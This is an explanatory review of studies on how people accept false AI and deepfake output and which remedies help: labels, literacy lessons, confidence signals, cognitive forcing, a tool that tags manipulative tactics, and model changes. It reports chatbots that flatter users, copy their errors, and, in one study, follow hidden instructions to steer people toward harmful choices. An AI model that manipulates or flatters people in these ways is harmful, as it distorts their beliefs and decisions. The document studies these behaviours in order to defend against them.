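When a particular item is labeled, people don't have to work out for themselves what to doubt. Clark and Lewandowsky tested how well such labels work on deepfakes in three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Some participants learned beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and in the second experiment others received only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Afterwards, participants rated whether the person had done it and explained why.

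| Judged the person guilty because of the video | No warning | Warned that deepfakes exist | Told that this video is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, deepfake | – | – | 53.3% |
| Experiment 2, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Experiment 2, real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Experiment 3, deepfake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Experiment 3, real video | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

In the first two experiments, a comparison group watched a version with noise covering the confession, and only 10% to 12% judged Carter guilty because of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect in the second experiment.

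Many people who believed the warning still relied on the video, so disbelief doesn't explain its remaining influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who believed the video was fake (54%) still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty, as did 12 of the 23 who didn't believe it was fake (52%). In the other two experiments, 45% and 50% of those who had received a warning and thought the video was fake still used it as evidence of guilt. This resembles the continued influence of corrected misinformation, except that here people learned the information was false before they saw it.

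The people in these stories were invented, which may have affected the answers. A participant who knew that Carter didn't exist had to decide whether he was guilty within the story, and might have taken the confession as part of the plot even though the video was fake within the story too. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out this confusion, although none of the participants' written explanations showed it. Petrova describes research with a similar pattern, in which viewers in two countries found deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine material, but the politicians' reputations still suffered.

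People who received the general warning judged Carter's guilt about as cautiously as those told that the video was fake, yet they were no more likely than unwarned people to think it was a deepfake. They were also less sure of his guilt when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because such warnings may spread doubt about all video evidence. Specific labels carry a similar risk when they are wrong. People who watched the real video of Carter were less likely to judge him guilty if the researchers had falsely told them it was a deepfake. A guilty politician could exploit this by calling a genuine recording fake.

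Discrediting the person in a deepfake doesn't seem to make a warning label more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) tested a video in which a supposed witness accused someone of a crime, and undermining the witness's credibility added nothing to the warning's effect. Spearing and colleagues, by contrast, found that discrediting the AI made a correction more effective. The results may differ because people who know a video is fake have little use for information about the witness, whereas a vague correction of an article leaves many of its arguments unrefuted.

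### Why fact-checkers' labels work better

Ibrahim and colleagues cite Martel and Rand (2024), who found that fact-checkers' warning labels reduce both belief in false content and sharing of it, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. This is consistent with the deepfake experiments, in which specific labels also reduced the influence of false content but did not eliminate it.

It is also compatible with the failure of general disclaimers, because a fact-checker has already found the error, while a disclaimer leaves the reader to find it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may find flattery harder to discount than a false headline, because flattery is a favourable judgment of themselves and the headline is about the outside world.

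Chatbot answers are harder to label this way. One fact-check of a popular headline can serve millions of readers, but a chatbot writes each answer for one person, who usually reads it before anyone else can check it. Software could do the checking, but its mistakes would mislead people too, as ChatGPT's mistakes did in an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were human. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention New York's S9051B, a bill about AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. They note that such proposals have focused on disclosing that a chatbot is AI. A banner with this type of disclosure had no detectable effect in their experiment.

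The disclosure could still be useful despite that result, because people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human, and the experiment didn't test anyone who was mistaken about that. But the evidence gives no reason to expect it to protect people from flattery or false beliefs. A reminder that a chatbot is artificial may not even address the belief that it is conscious, since someone can know it is artificial and still believe it loves them.

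In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act, as passed in 2024, set this duty to begin in August 2026. In the deepfake experiments, specific labels clearly reduced the influence of the videos, which partly supports the rule. But even with those labels, roughly half of viewers still relied on a confession that never happened, and someone who makes a deepfake to ruin a rival is unlikely to label it. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest also removing or prohibiting such videos. Removal would prevent more of the harm than labelling, but removing a genuine video by mistake would also do more damage than mislabelling it.

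Disclaimers about errors may do more to protect companies than users, though courts and tribunals haven't always accepted them as a defence. Blanchard and colleagues point to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that correct information was available elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. A company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to prevent them that small print telling customers to check doesn't provide.

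## What reduces acceptance of false output when warnings do not?

In recent trials, people were better able to resist flawed or manipulative output when they got signals about particular answers or tactics, or when questions made them examine an AI's plan before accepting it. Short lessons about how AI works have helped less. Developers can also change the model, but users may like the result less. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback on earlier answers helped people decide whom to trust, but chatbot users seldom get such feedback.

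### Lessons about AI

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 final-year high school students in Estonia. They randomly assigned 19 students to read about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a GPT-4o solution they could accept or reject. Four of the solutions were wrong.

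As with warnings, a lesson's value depends on both kinds of mistake, and the last two columns of this table combine them. The bottom two rows show results calculated for hypothetical students who reject everything or accept everything.

| | Followed wrong advice | Ignored right advice | Total mistakes if ChatGPT is right half the time | Total mistakes if ChatGPT is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
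| No lesson | 55.9% | 19.1% | 37.5% | 22.8% |
| Lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

The students who had the lesson followed wrong advice slightly less often, but there were so few students that the true effect could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. They also ignored right advice more often, and that difference was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell which solutions were wrong.

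Students who rejected a wrong answer also usually failed to find the right one. Across both groups, they rejected a wrong solution 69 times but went on to solve the puzzle only 22 times.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned why LLMs make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, but half the suggestions left out important details and tended to produce poor answers.

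Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor suggestions, compared with 66.7% for the others. They accepted nearly as many of the good suggestions (74.4%, compared with 79.2%). When they used a poor suggestion, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better.

This looks more like pupils telling good suggestions from poor ones than distrusting all of them, although the workshop's effects on the two kinds did not differ significantly. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The pupils mostly had to notice that an answer was incomplete or off the point, which may be easier than noticing that a fluent, relevant answer is false.

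Education can also affect whether people intend to consult a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to see a short animation, a set of images or neither, and analysed results from 592 of them. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 with neither. Intentions did not change for lower-risk problems, where mistakes would matter less. The main outcome was what people intended to ask, which doesn't show whether they would have spotted a wrong answer.

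Users can also learn to ask questions in ways that discourage sycophancy. In Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, people ranked items with an AI's help, and training in prompting and AI literacy made the AI less likely to copy their incorrect rankings. However, their errors still affected its advice through the rest of the conversation. When this happened, both the advice and people's final rankings were worse.

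### A traffic light for doctors

In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team asked 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six fictitious patients. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The team randomly chose which physicians also received information about each recommendation.

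The extra information had two parts. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which reminded physicians that it makes mistakes. The other was a numerical rating and a coloured signal for the particular case. According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
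- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 60%, 75% and 90% would produce a red signal because they average 75%. Ratings of 80%, 90% and 95% would produce an orange signal because they average about 88%.

Across all six patients, physicians with the extra information scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the information made no difference when ChatGPT was right, the gain on the three cases with flawed advice would be about 15 points. The earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that flawed advice lowered the overall score by 14.0 points, so the extra information may have recovered about half of that loss.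 The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

The overall score depends on using good advice as well as resisting bad advice, so making physicians reject everything would probably not have raised it. But the average could have risen even if physicians did somewhat worse on the cases where the advice was sound. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from the coloured signal, because the physicians who saw it also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy.

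The signal's accuracy depends on the models that produce it. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they tend to make themselves. If all three models shared a misconception, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

### Showing how sure the model is

A chatbot could more easily display its own confidence, but users may misinterpret it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident". Some thought the number was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One said that high confidence would mean the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

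The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. They varied whether the answer was right and, for most participants, whether it came with a sign of high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a very small difference given that one of the low-confidence signs was a label of "30%". They also rated right answers only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones.

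The confidence labels in this experiment were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so it doesn't show how much accurate labels would help. But people barely reacted to the labels, so even accurate ones might do little.

More detailed uncertainty information doesn't necessarily reduce acceptance of false output. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with an LLM that was wrong on four of them. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

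None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the LLM more, perhaps because a few red words made the rest of the answer look reliable. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, so they may have relied on the scores instead of checking.

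Expressing uncertainty in ordinary language may work better than using numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people trust hesitant wording less. But hedges are useful only if they reflect how likely the model is to be right.

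### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgments. A doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique's use with AI to Buçinca and others, who found in 2021 that it reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome.

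Making people slow down isn't enough. Students in Puppart and Aru's study followed wrong solutions less often when they took longer to decide, but they also ignored right ones more often. These are only correlations, and students may have taken longer because they already doubted the answer. Still, they suggest that people need to use the extra time to check whether the particular answer is wrong.

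Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of directing that effort. In their experiment, 214 people used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI gave them a draft and its plan for producing it. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if one step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

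Questioning the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the task more mentally demanding. Combining this with imagining a different step brought no extra benefit and may have been worse. Questioning assumptions may have worked best because it can reveal a flaw already in the plan. For example, a plan to summarise customer complaints might assume that every review is about the same version of the product. Imagining a different step produces an alternative but doesn't necessarily show that anything is wrong with the original.

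People nevertheless thought imagining a different step was more helpful. A company that chose between these designs based on users' preferences could therefore pick the less effective one.

*Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing people to think can make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. If an interface interrupts every answer, people may learn to click through without thinking. Interrupting only the answers most likely to be wrong would reduce this risk but, like the physicians' traffic light, it requires a good way of identifying them.

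A gentler approach is to show people how the AI is influencing them and let them decide what to do. Welzel and Vincent built a writing tool that shows in real time how closely a person's text resembles the AI's suggestions. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they were borrowing. This doesn't show that the tool protects anyone from false output. The sample was tiny, and the tool measures similarity rather than accuracy, so a false claim that someone puts into their own words may score low.

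### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation. In the study, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For instance, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

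About half of the participants used the chatbot through DISARM, the researchers' interface. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then tagged replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

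| Average change during the conversation, on a 100-point scale | Ordinary chat | Chat with DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Confidence in that rating | +11.2 | +10.7 |

People who used DISARM distrusted the chatbot and also changed their beliefs 78% less, a far larger reduction than Orchinik and Rand found with general warnings about persuasion. The two studies aren't directly comparable. DISARM's opening notice was also a warning, so the experiment can't show how much the tags added.

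The users didn't usually confront the chatbot. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. They more often disputed its arguments, explained why its advice didn't suit them or asked for something more specific.

The tags were unrealistically accurate because Smith and colleagues took them from the chatbot's hidden plan for each reply. Nobody outside the company running a real chatbot would have access to such a plan, and many chatbots don't make one. When the researchers had an LLM identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with one another.

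Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so rejecting its advice was always the right response. A tool like DISARM would sometimes flag honest advice by mistake, such as a warning that a symptom needs urgent attention. Researchers would need to include an honest chatbot to find out how much good advice people would then reject.

### Changing the model

All these remedies require something of the user. Developers can instead try to make the output less misleading. Simple instructions sometimes help, such as telling the model to use only accurate claims (Costello and colleagues) or to put accuracy before agreement (Naveed and Fain). Giving users broader answers, as Leung and Urminsky did, can also help.

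In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious kind of false impression. They asked people in Britain to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a political issue. An AI then wrote another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. Other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

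Writers came across as more confident and more extreme when they used AI than they did in their own words. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet in the main study they preferred the AI's paragraph 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. Telling them about the distortion didn't change their preferences or how often they edited. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not clearly reduce the distortion.

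The researchers then used readers' ratings to train two reward models, which are programs that score text so that another system can choose between versions. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used the writer's notes to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The AI wrote several versions, and the system picked the one whose predicted score was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. If the writer's paragraph was predicted to score 70 out of 100 and the AI's versions 72, 78 and 85, the system would pick the version with a score of 72.

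| | Ordinary AI | AI with reward models |
|---|---|---|
| How much more extreme writers seemed with AI, in points out of 100 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| Writers who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own | 58.9% | 48.8% |

The system removed about half of the distortion but made the AI's text less popular. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so choosing less extreme paragraphs also removed some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. The AI's boost to each fell by about 27%.

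Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make writing assistants distort less unless someone can resolve this conflict. The distortion may even benefit some users. In a later experiment, the paragraphs AI distorted most were more persuasive than the writers' own, while those it distorted little were not. A campaigner might accept seeming more extreme in exchange for changing more minds, and readers have no say in that choice.

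The commercial pressure may be weaker than these figures suggest. Writers compared the AI's paragraph with their own, not with one from a rival product, so the experiment doesn't show how many customers a company would lose. People also generally prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, but not necessarily one that flatters them more than usual.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. Users had complained about the update, which shows that excessive flattery can also lose a company goodwill, at least when users notice it. Subtler flattery and distortion are less likely to provoke complaints, so a developer that relies on users' ratings may never find out about them. It would have to test directly whether people hold more accurate beliefs after using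 its model, and be willing to release a version that does better on that test even if users like it a little less.
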